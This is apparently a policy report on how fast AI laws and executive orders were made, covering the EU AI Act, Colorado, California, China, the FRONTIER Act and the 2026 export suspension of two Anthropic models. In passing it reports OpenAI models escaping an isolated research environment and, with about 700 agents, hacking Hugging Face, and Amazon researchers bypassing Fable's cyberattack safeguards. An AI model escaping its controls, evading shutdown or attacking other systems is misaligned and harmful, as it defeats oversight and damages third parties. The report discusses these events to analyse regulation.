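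The high-risk duties ran into trouble first, despite years of preparation. Companies were supposed to meet them from 2 August 2026 with the help of detailed technical standards, but Europe's standards bodies fell far behind. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to several digital laws. The part on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a National Law Review article from that month. Most high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. Legislators also added a ban on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material to the Omnibus, which the Commission had not proposed.

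The Omnibus took about eight months, less time than the law it amended, and the Commission supported it with a staff paper instead of a full impact assessment. The approaching deadline also weakened the bargaining position of anyone who wanted a longer debate, because without an agreement the duties would have begun before the standards were ready. Companies that had spent money to comply on time gained nothing from doing so.

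The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which negotiators wrote in a hurry, took effect on schedule, while lawmakers had to postpone the high-risk duties they had prepared for years. This is a weak argument for writing laws quickly, because the rules on general-purpose models mainly affect a small number of large developers, whereas the high-risk duties reach thousands of companies that need to know in detail what counts as compliance. Lawmakers had taken enough time to draft the high-risk duties, but they had set a start date that depended on work other people had not done.

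### Colorado's 28 days

Colorado passed a law with much the same scope as the EU's high-risk rules, in far less time. State senator Robert Rodriguez introduced the bill on 10 April 2024, and the legislature passed it on 8 May, the last day of its session. It required companies that built or used AI for important decisions, including those about jobs, loans and housing, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, assess their systems every year and tell people when AI had contributed to their rejection. Legislators from many states had already discussed such rules in a working group, and Rodriguez's text resembled a Connecticut bill that the governor there opposed.

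Governor Jared Polis signed the act on 17 May and, in his signing letter, asked the legislature to improve it before it took effect in February 2026, in effect treating the intervening twenty months as extra drafting time. A task force reported in February 2025 that companies and consumer groups could agree on some smaller changes but remained far apart on the main duties. A bill to rewrite the act failed that May. Legislators tried again in August, at a special session that Polis had called mainly for the state budget, but could not agree and only postponed the start date to 30 June 2026.

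Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department, Broadband Breakfast reports. The duties in the original act never applied to anyone. The new law relies on notices to the people affected, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center complains that it removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

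The act was hasty by most of the four tests, though it was not premature. Researchers had documented discriminatory hiring and lending software long before 2024, so legislators knew which harms they wanted to prevent. They knew less about what compliance would cost a hospital or a small bank, and 28 days gave those organisations little time to explain it. Speed was only part of the problem, because two more years of talks also failed to produce an agreement. The two sides disagreed about who should pay for preventing discrimination and who should be liable when prevention failed. A longer debate in 2024 might have revealed this and stopped the bill, as opposition stopped Connecticut's version that year. Instead, the bill passed, and Coloradans had two years of uncertainty without the protection the act was meant to provide.

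### California's second attempt

SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, spent almost seven months in California's legislature. It covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train. It would have required their developers to write safety plans, be able to shut the models down, and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes such as mass deaths. In August, two weeks before the final vote, a committee removed a proposed state agency and the criminal penalties for false statements, and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. Anthropic had asked for several of these changes and then cautiously favoured the bill, while OpenAI opposed it and preferred federal rules.

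In his veto message of 29 September 2024, Governor Newsom objected mainly to what SB 1047 targeted. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a model would be used in risky settings. In this report's terms, he was calling the bill premature. It would be hard to call it hasty after so many hearings and amendments.

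Wiener's next bill, SB 53, began in January 2025 as a narrower measure, chiefly to protect whistleblowers at AI companies. He added transparency duties in July, a few weeks after Newsom's expert panel published its final report. The panel had released a draft for comment in March. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical incidents, normally within fifteen days. It has no general duty of care or shutdown requirement. A September amendment removed a requirement for outside audits starting in 2030. Newsom signed the bill exactly one year after his veto.

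SB 53 kept the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold, so the objection that small models can be dangerous applies to the law Newsom signed as well as to the bill he vetoed. But a badly targeted disclosure rule does less damage than a badly targeted liability rule, and the state's technology department must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year. The wait produced an expert report and a text that more companies could accept, but it also led to much weaker duties and left a year without any. SB 1047 would not have prevented any known catastrophe in that year, so the delay seems in hindsight to have done little harm, though nobody could have been sure of that in 2024.

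### China's three months

China's internet regulator published draft measures on generative AI on 11 April 2023, took public comments until 10 May, and released the final text with six other agencies on 13 July. The rules took effect on 15 August.

The draft required training data and AI output to be true and accurate, which no developer of a language model could guarantee. In the final text, which the agencies called "interim", they asked developers to take effective measures to improve accuracy. They also exempted research and products that are not offered to the public in China. They dropped the draft's own schedule of fines and its three-month deadline for retraining a model that had produced forbidden content.

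These changes took about three months, which is quick for any legal system. A month of comments was evidently enough for companies and researchers to point out the worst technical mistakes. But the agencies did not publish the evidence behind their choices, and the requirement that AI output uphold "core socialist values" remained. Critics of that requirement had no independent court or legislature to turn to. China's measures are therefore a good example of correcting technical mistakes quickly, but not of consulting the public on political questions.

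### One draft, eleven bills

In the US Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June 2026. They had negotiated for months before that, according to LawAI, a legal think tank. They had not yet introduced the draft as a bill. In *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, Obernolte's office invited companies, experts and the public to suggest improvements first.

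The draft applied its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They would have to publish a safety plan, hire licensed auditors every six months and disclose the risks they had assessed before each release, or face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. In return, states could not regulate how companies build AI models. Both the main duties and the freeze on state laws would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that lawyers at DLA Piper saw the influence of the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois in the draft.

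The freeze drew most of the opposition. Hendrix reports that two technology trade groups supported the draft, while the AFL-CIO union federation and the consumer groups Public Citizen and Public Knowledge criticised its treatment of state laws. The leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI wrote that the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". On 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states wrote to oppose the freeze, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House's scepticism of any strict requirements on companies was another obstacle.

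The draft also covered research, school curricula, job training and cybersecurity, and as a single bill it could have gone to as many as eight House committees. If each committee independently had an 80% chance of approving it, the chance of clearing all eight would be about 17%, as with the eight veto points described earlier. Obernolte and Trahan split the package into eleven bills so that each could go to the committee responsible for its subject. The House Science Committee approved its share in July. Saxena gives eleven as both the number of bills in the split and the number approved, so it is unclear whether any went unapproved.

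Splitting the package helped the less controversial parts, such as research funding. The frontier safety rules became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte, Trahan and four other members introduced on 23 July. The House sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows no further action as of early September.

### What seven weeks of comments changed

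In the seven weeks between the draft and the FRONTIER Act, the sponsors narrowed the freeze on state laws from the whole subject of how companies build AI models to three topics that the bill itself covers: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. Public Knowledge had opposed the draft over the scope of its freeze but endorsed the bill as "the best proposal (so far)", according to the *ICYMI* from Rep. Trahan's office.

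The deadline for reporting a safety incident fell from fifteen days to 72 hours, as *Congress moves at tech pace* notes. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require no actual harm. A developer would have to report that a model had escaped its control, for instance, even if the model had damaged nothing. The sponsors also replaced the single revenue threshold with tiers based on revenue and on spending over three years. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the duties at each level:

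| Who is covered | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Every developer of a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly audit; register with the government |
| Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Also pay a licensed outside organisation to assess risks continuously |

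The bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order. As written, this emergency power does well on the tests of haste because the Secretary must state the reasons for an order and the order expires automatically.

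Other parts would be harder to correct. The proposed head of AI security at the Commerce Department could raise the computing threshold by rule, which would keep the law from covering ordinary models as computing gets cheaper. The summary mentions no power to lower it, so only Congress could respond if smaller models turned out to be dangerous. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, also complained that the limit on state laws would start at once and never expire, while the market for licensed auditors would take years to develop. The comments had improved the bill's coverage of the subject, but the June draft's limit on state laws was easier to reverse because it would have expired after three years.

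### An incident, then a recess

Two days before the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI disclosed that two of its most advanced models had escaped an isolated research environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 agents (running copies of a model that can act on their own) had joined the attack.

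Members of Congress used the attack immediately. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Obernolte's office, the Republican co-sponsor Erin Houchin cites it as the kind of event companies should have to disclose. But the sponsors had spent the seven weeks before the attack working on the text, so it gave them an argument for their bill and probably little of its content, as Kingdon's theory of policy windows predicts.

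The AI Kill Switch Act appeared on the same day. Sponsored by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, it would let the Homeland Security Secretary order a dangerous model slowed or shut down. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) lists possible triggers, including ten deaths, $100 million in economic damage, or an AI system's attempt to evade a shutdown order. Fines could reach $20 million a day. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophe as at least fifty deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. The two bills' sponsors disagree about which department should be in charge and how much harm justifies an order, and if Congress rushes, it might pass whichever bill is most readily available.

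Pressure rose again in September, when current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned that AI could threaten human survival. Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) asked for a vote on their bill to create a federal programme that evaluates AI systems, writing that Congress "cannot delay legislating to address frontier AI risks much longer" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). More than 100 House Democrats asked Speaker Johnson to cancel the recess, according to Saxena. Johnson told CNN that Congress should "not smother American innovation" with burdensome rules and signalled that the House would not act before the elections. President Trump called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax.

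The House did vote on a bill about who pays for data centres' electricity, as St. George (2026) describes in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs*. It then went into recess early and did not return until after the elections, according to McDaniel (2026) in *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI*.

The FRONTIER Act was delayed mainly because it combined disclosure and outside audits with a limit on state laws. Saxena reports that Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley, said large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and audits. A bill limited to those two subjects might have moved quickly. The limit on state laws was the part Republicans and the industry most wanted and many Democrats most disliked. That bargain was also the reason the bill had sponsors from both parties.

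### The rewrite of November

Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote in December, perhaps on a single bill that recombined the parts of the package. After the elections gave Democrats control of both chambers starting in January, Trahan had less reason to accept his terms.

Broadband Breakfast reports that on 19 November she released a summary of a new version that would let stronger state laws survive. The full text was still not public ten days later, and the summary leaves open who would decide whether a state law is stronger. If California required faster incident reports than the federal law but exempted more companies, a court would have to weigh one difference against the other. The new version also adds duties on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, according to Lau and colleagues. Obernolte, who has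 not endorsed the changes, still hoped in late November to pass the summer's legislation before the new Congress met on 3 January, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026).

Much of the FRONTIER Act has been public since June, but under the first test of haste, the time to examine its new clauses on state laws and self-improving AI starts in November. If Congress attached those clauses to a large spending bill before Christmas, members would have had a few weeks at most to examine them.

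Democrats also began to argue about which committee should handle AI next year. Lieu had privately suggested a special bipartisan House committee, and in October Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next Speaker, did not rule one out. In November some incoming committee chairs lobbied against the idea to protect their authority. A similar plan for a joint committee suffered a setback on 1 December, when its most prominent backer, Chris Van Hollen, failed to unseat Chuck Schumer in the Senate leadership race. A special committee could spare the next bill eight committee referrals, but the chairs who would lose power can delay its creation. Meanwhile, more than two dozen House members have formed a caucus that plans to investigate AI incidents quickly and advise Congress on them, though it cannot approve bills.

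Members of Congress keep proposing rival AI bills in response to the same warnings. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a new agency exists. Another bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would only have the government track how far AI systems are automating AI research. Rep. Whitesides's office presents it as a response to a July statement signed by more than 1,300 employees of AI companies.

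Accounts from early December mention no hearing or vote on the FRONTIER Act. Keith reports that at a panel in Washington on 1 December, a state legislator and a privacy advocate doubted that a comprehensive AI law would pass within a year, while the head of a technology trade group expected some federal movement. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* notes that Trump can still veto a bill and that most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will have 56.

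On the same day, however, the House sent Trump a bill to speed up permits for energy projects, which the AI industry wanted for its data centres. Senators had introduced it only in September. Common Dreams' *'Death Sentence for Our Planet'* (2026), a hostile account, quotes opponents who say that the bill skipped the usual committee hearings in the Senate. After a scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia, Congress may also add limits on chip exports to the yearly defence bill, which the leaders of both parties in the House support doing. The outgoing Congress was therefore able to move quickly on measures that party leaders or a large industry already wanted.

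### Speed, aim and delay

The table applies the four tests. For bills that never became law, the last column describes what would have happened.

| Measure | Time | Evidence | Consultation | Ease of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | About a year after ChatGPT; final terms in weeks | Thin | Weak before the law, broad afterwards | Threshold easy, duties harder |
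| EU high-risk duties | Years, with no single trigger | Fairly good, but standards unfinished | Broad | Postponed in eight months |
| EU Omnibus | Eight months | Limited | Limited | Needs another EU law |
| Colorado's 2024 act | 28 days | Good on discrimination, weak on costs | Short | Replaced after two years |
| SB 1047 | Seven months | Mostly predictions | Broad | Hard |
| SB 53 | A year after the veto | Expert report | Broad | Yearly review of definitions |
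| China's 2023 measures | Three months from draft to final text | Little disclosed | One month of comments | Easy for the agencies |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Seven weeks from draft to bill; pending since | Incidents and state laws | Fairly broad | Mixed; limit on states permanent |

Colorado's act comes closest to a failure caused by speed, although a slower legislature might have passed nothing, since the two sides later failed to agree. Newsom thought SB 1047 was badly aimed, and his veto stopped it before anyone could test that opinion. The EU's high-risk duties failed because of their timetable. Lawmakers knew what they wanted from companies but set a deadline that arrived before companies could know how to comply. The rules for general-purpose models had the most hurried final negotiation of any European provision here, and it is too early to call them a failure or a success.

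In Congress the problem is delay. The FRONTIER Act might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, since auditors could have either found or missed the weakness in OpenAI's test environment. The clearer effect of the delay is that officials have no right to a prompt account of such incidents, which a federal reporting rule would have given them. For now, House Democrats can only ask for one. The National Law Review reports that committee leaders have requested notice from five companies within 48 hours.

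So far, more AI bills have stalled than have been rushed into law. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that opposes a patchwork of state laws, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, or fewer than one in eight. Most of these bills did not concern frontier models, and most bills on any subject fail, so the count is weak evidence about haste. But frontier bills have also struggled. Utah's passed a House committee without dissent in 2026, then died in the Senate after the White House objected.

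Anthropic warned about knee-jerk regulation after a serious incident, and this record does not yet refute that warning. The attack on Hugging Face was alarming, but it caused no known deaths and the public could easily ignore it. New arguments followed within two days, but Congress passed no statute in response in more than four months. This is some evidence that the chance of a rushed law, q in the earlier example, is low after an incident of this size. It is much weaker evidence of what Congress would do if an AI system shut down a city's hospitals.

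## Orders issued by the executive, and the June 2026 suspension of two Anthropic models

In June 2026, while Congress debated new AI laws, the Commerce Department applied existing export law to Anthropic's two newest models, and the company switched both off for every customer three days after releasing them. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the US government had never before explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

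### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before the suspension, President Trump had chosen a voluntary system. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) to use classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to design this system.

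Trump also gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse through which companies and agencies would find software flaws and coordinate repairs. He told the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. This is close to what Kapoor and Narayanan mean by resilience.

The White House had already invited AI executives to the signing of a nearly identical draft in late May, then abruptly postponed the event (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Trump said he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. The May draft gave the government up to 90 days of access, while some industry officials wanted 14 (BGR, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*).

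The signed order says only that its section on frontier models does not authorise a licensing requirement. A later clause preserves whatever authority agencies have under other laws, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) therefore overstates the order's effect when it describes it as explicitly barring mandatory licensing.

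### From release to shutdown in three days

Officials were already worried about Anthropic's Mythos models, which can find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks. In April, the company gave the first model to 12 American technology and financial firms so they could repair their own systems, and it later added about 40 more. The administration approved a further list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad. Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 others, Herrera and Nolan write, citing the *Washington Post*. One was a South Korean telecoms firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. The White House says it first threatened export controls around this time because of foreign access to Mythos, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

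On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of partners. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards against use in cyberattacks. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

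Two days later, Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned on a call with White House officials that his researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Officials encouraged Jassy to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. He added that he was also worried about the hacking abilities of other companies' models. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

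Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull Fable. A source at the company said it was given 90 minutes in a 1 p.m. call to take both models down, with no details of the threat. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. From then on, Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for everyone but left its older models online.

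Negotiations took more than two weeks. On 26 June, the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks certain requests. The company reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the classifier stops Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

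### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick's order was an is-informed letter, a private notice that a given export needs a licence. The Commerce Department sends such letters under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the regulations based on it, and they take effect without public comment. The department has often used them to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. No earlier letter is known to have covered a frontier model or every foreign national in the world.

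The department did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg obtained a copy and published it on 16 June. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions that Lutnick cited. The first concerns military-intelligence uses by parties from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China. But the order also covered British and Japanese users, and Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The second provision lets the government set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

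Even if the models are controlled technology, it is unclear whether using one amounts to receiving an export. The regulations treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But a Fable user sends a question and receives an answer, while the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on Anthropic's servers. Under Commerce's 2016 rule, potential access to a technology does not count as its release, and the department has long treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

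Commerce could answer that a user can copy much of a model through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review essay finds this unconvincing because the regulations treat ordinary software differently. Giving a foreigner in the United States the version of a program that a computer runs does not count as an export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the human-readable source code from it.

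*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) offers the government a better argument, that a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they help someone build or use tools for cyberattacks. But Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any dangerous category of answer. Rozenshtein also notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted the law already covered it. Writing before the letter was public, he called the legal framework plausible on its face. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told *Fortune* that the letter stood on "very shaky legal ground".

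The one customer lawsuit that might have forced a ruling on whether the order was lawful ended without one. Legion LegalTech, an American company, sued on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026), but it dropped the suit once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Commerce can therefore use the same legal theory again, and a future target will know no more than Anthropic did about whether the theory is lawful.

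### Two accounts of the flaw

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, gave the administration's account on X the day after the order. He wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, that officials asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the administration "reluctantly" imposed the controls after he refused (Tom's Hardware, *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*). Senior officials told Politico that the order was a last resort after hours of asking for cooperation (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*).

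According to Anthropic, the bypass barely mattered. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. In the demonstration the company reviewed, the model had found a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known. Anthropic later tested other models on the same material, and weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. The company's first statement did not mention that, in one case, Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. All eight other models Anthropic tried could do this too, including Haiku 4.5, one of its small models.

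Anthropic attributes the result to how it sets its classifiers. They block clearly dangerous requests, such as one to build a chain of exploits, and also many harmless ones as a safety margin. A minor bypass unblocks only the harmless requests in that margin. A universal bypass is far more serious because it would unlock a whole class of attacks. Anthropic says nobody had found one for Fable by 30 June.

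Anthropic is a party to the dispute, with a $965 billion valuation and a planned stock market listing at stake, and outsiders cannot repeat the comparison because the government's evidence is not public. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, the head of a security company, whose assessment provides a partial check. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed far out of proportion. Anthropic also says that the government's testers found both sets of safeguards "extraordinarily strong", but this is the company's description of their view.

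The two accounts agree that Amazon found a bypass and that Anthropic would not withdraw Fable because of it. They differ on how much the bypass would help an attacker. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's examples gave attackers nothing new. The administration could still argue that the gap in Fable's safeguards mattered more than the examples, because only those safeguards keep the public from abilities that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous to release. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus made a related point in Kahn (2026), *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, writing that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it.

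Other parts of the administration's case are harder to assess. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported suspicions that a group linked to China had used Mythos, but it was unclear how officials knew. Anthropic said the White House had not raised the suspected access in their talks. If that access was the real reason for the order, a new filter for Fable was an odd condition for lifting it.

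### How the order does on the four tests

Lutnick's letter came about a day after Jassy's warning. But officials had threatened the same measure weeks earlier, and the *Post* reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency controls before Fable came out. If the timeline starts with those earlier events, the government had time to prepare a narrower order, decide what evidence it would require, and ask whether a company could check nationality at all.

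The government did a poor job of presenting evidence for the order. Anthropic says that by the evening of 12 June the government had given it only spoken evidence, and the letter contained no specifics. Officials may have had good reason to keep a method of attack secret for a few days, but they could still have told the company in writing what they feared and told the public how serious they thought the threat was.

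Consultation was poor even if the official's memory of Friday morning is right. Officials spoke to Anthropic and to Amazon, which had reported the problem, but the order also affected hospitals, software companies and researchers in allied countries, who learned of it when the models became unavailable. Officials would have learned from one conversation with an engineer about nationality checks that barring foreigners meant cutting off all users.

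The order's scope also fits the danger poorly. An American criminal could have used Amazon's technique as easily as a foreign criminal, yet on paper Americans kept their access. The order also cut off access for foreign employees at Anthropic who might have helped repair the safeguards. Its scope was probably set this way because export law sorts people by nationality.

Commerce could lift the controls without a vote or a new rule, but the decision was entirely the department's. By 18 June, talks in Washington had reached an impasse, and Herrera and Nolan could not establish what would end it. According to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*, the department also kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

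### Whether an emergency called for it

Officials can reply that these tests expect too much of people who have just heard that attackers may have a powerful hacking tool. On Thursday night, they could not know whether Amazon had found a minor gap or the first sign of a major one. A wrongly suspended model can be restored in weeks, but nobody can undo an attack on a bank or a power grid.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the limits of this reply. Suppose that Fable is worth 10 units a day to its users and that, if the bypass helps attackers, each day online does 400 units of damage. If the chance that it helps them is 5%, the expected damage is 20 units a day, which exceeds the model's value, so officials should suspend it at once. If three days of testing then cut the chance to 1%, the expected damage falls to 4 units a day, and officials should restore access. Over an 18-day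 suspension, users lose 180 units, 150 of them after the tests.

The reply is therefore strong for the first few days and weaker after that. Even a small chance of serious harm can justify switching off a model that its developer can switch back on, but the case for keeping it off has to improve as evidence comes in. Anthropic was already saying on 12 June that other public models could find the same flaws, and a few laboratories could probably have checked that claim within days. There is no public record of how long the government took to check it, or of how much of the 18 days went into training and testing the new classifier.

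The classifier is some evidence for the administration's position, because it shows that Anthropic could block the technique when pressed. But it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. In the first week, officials reportedly demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass. A filter for one technique does not meet that demand, and many security experts say that no developer knows how to build such safeguards.

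Some effects outlasted the suspension. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls a country's infrastructure can unplug it. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress feared that AI companies would become less open with the government, which would be a serious loss if officials rely on them to report problems. Businesses that use frontier models also have to work out which of their foreign staff and automated tools might have access to a restricted model, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises.

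An emergency also gives officials a reason to treat similar models alike. An administration official told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos, so none posed the same threat. That is a reasonable basis for singling out Mythos 5, but a weaker one for Fable if officials were worried about Amazon's examples, which Anthropic says GPT-5.5 could match without any bypass.

### Three other orders

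Suspicion about the motive came largely from an earlier dispute. The Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's models. In early March, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". This designation, never before applied to an American business, barred defence contractors from using Anthropic's models on Pentagon work. Anthropic challenged it in court, and the case was still open in June.

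A military can reasonably refuse to depend on a supplier that limits how it may use a product. But the Pentagon could have bought from someone else, so it did not obviously need a measure that also bound its contractors. No new discovery about the models' safety prompted the designation. When the export order came, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the dispute. Published reasons would have helped him, because readers could have judged whether the order made sense apart from the dispute.

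Italy's suspension of ChatGPT in 2023 is the closest parallel abroad. On 20 March 2023, a software bug exposed some ChatGPT users' conversation titles and payment details. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. The authority published its reasons, including the lack of an age check and doubts about whether OpenAI could lawfully train on personal data. OpenAI blocked Italian users. In April, after meeting the company, the authority published a list of conditions to be met by 30 April, and ChatGPT returned on 28 April.

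The Italian authority also acted before it had heard the company properly. But OpenAI and the public then learned what would end the suspension. The order led to clearer privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data. It did not settle the larger question of training data. The authority fined OpenAI €15 million over that issue in December 2024, and the company said it would appeal.

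The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied how the Italian suspension affected programmers. They first compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries, and found that the Italians' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. In a later version with more than 36,000 programmers, they found that experienced Italians did less routine work, while beginners briefly produced more and better code. More Italians also began using tools that get around blocks. A short suspension may therefore do little lasting harm to users who have alternatives, as many of Fable's users did.

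President Biden's Commerce Department used the same export powers more slowly in the AI diffusion rule, which it issued in January 2025, a week before he left office. The rule sorted countries into three groups, capped the number of advanced chips that most of them could buy, and required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. The department invited comments only after issuing the rule, but it set most of the duties to begin four months later. Two days before that date, in May 2025, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, arguing that it would have "stifled American innovation". Thirteen months later, the same department restricted two American models with a private letter. Under the old rule, the department would have had a published category for model weights, though not for ordinary use of a model.

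| Order | Time from trigger | Evidence disclosed | Whom officials heard first | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's suspension of ChatGPT, 2023 | Ten days | Reasons published | OpenAI, mostly afterwards | Lifted after four weeks, on public conditions |
| AI diffusion rule, 2025 | No single trigger | Published with the rule | Comments invited afterwards | Dropped before most duties began |
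| Supply-chain designation, 2026 | Soon after contract talks failed | Disputed in court | Anthropic, in contract talks | Still in court in June |
| Export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | About a day | None | Amazon and, briefly, Anthropic | Lifted after 18 days, on negotiated terms |

Four orders are too few to show whether fast executive action usually goes wrong. Two of them targeted the same company under the same administration, so nobody can separate the effects of speed from those of hostility. The sample is also skewed, as it was for the famous laws, because outsiders mainly hear about the is-informed letters that leak or cause trouble. Finally, no one can observe what attackers would have done with Fable between 12 and 30 June.

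More narrowly, the cases show that an agency can make a frontier model unavailable worldwide in an afternoon, as long as the model runs on the developer's own servers, and that an order aimed at foreigners can shut out everyone. The Italian case shows that an authority can act within days and still publish its reasons, so speed alone does not explain why Commerce published none.

### After the suspension

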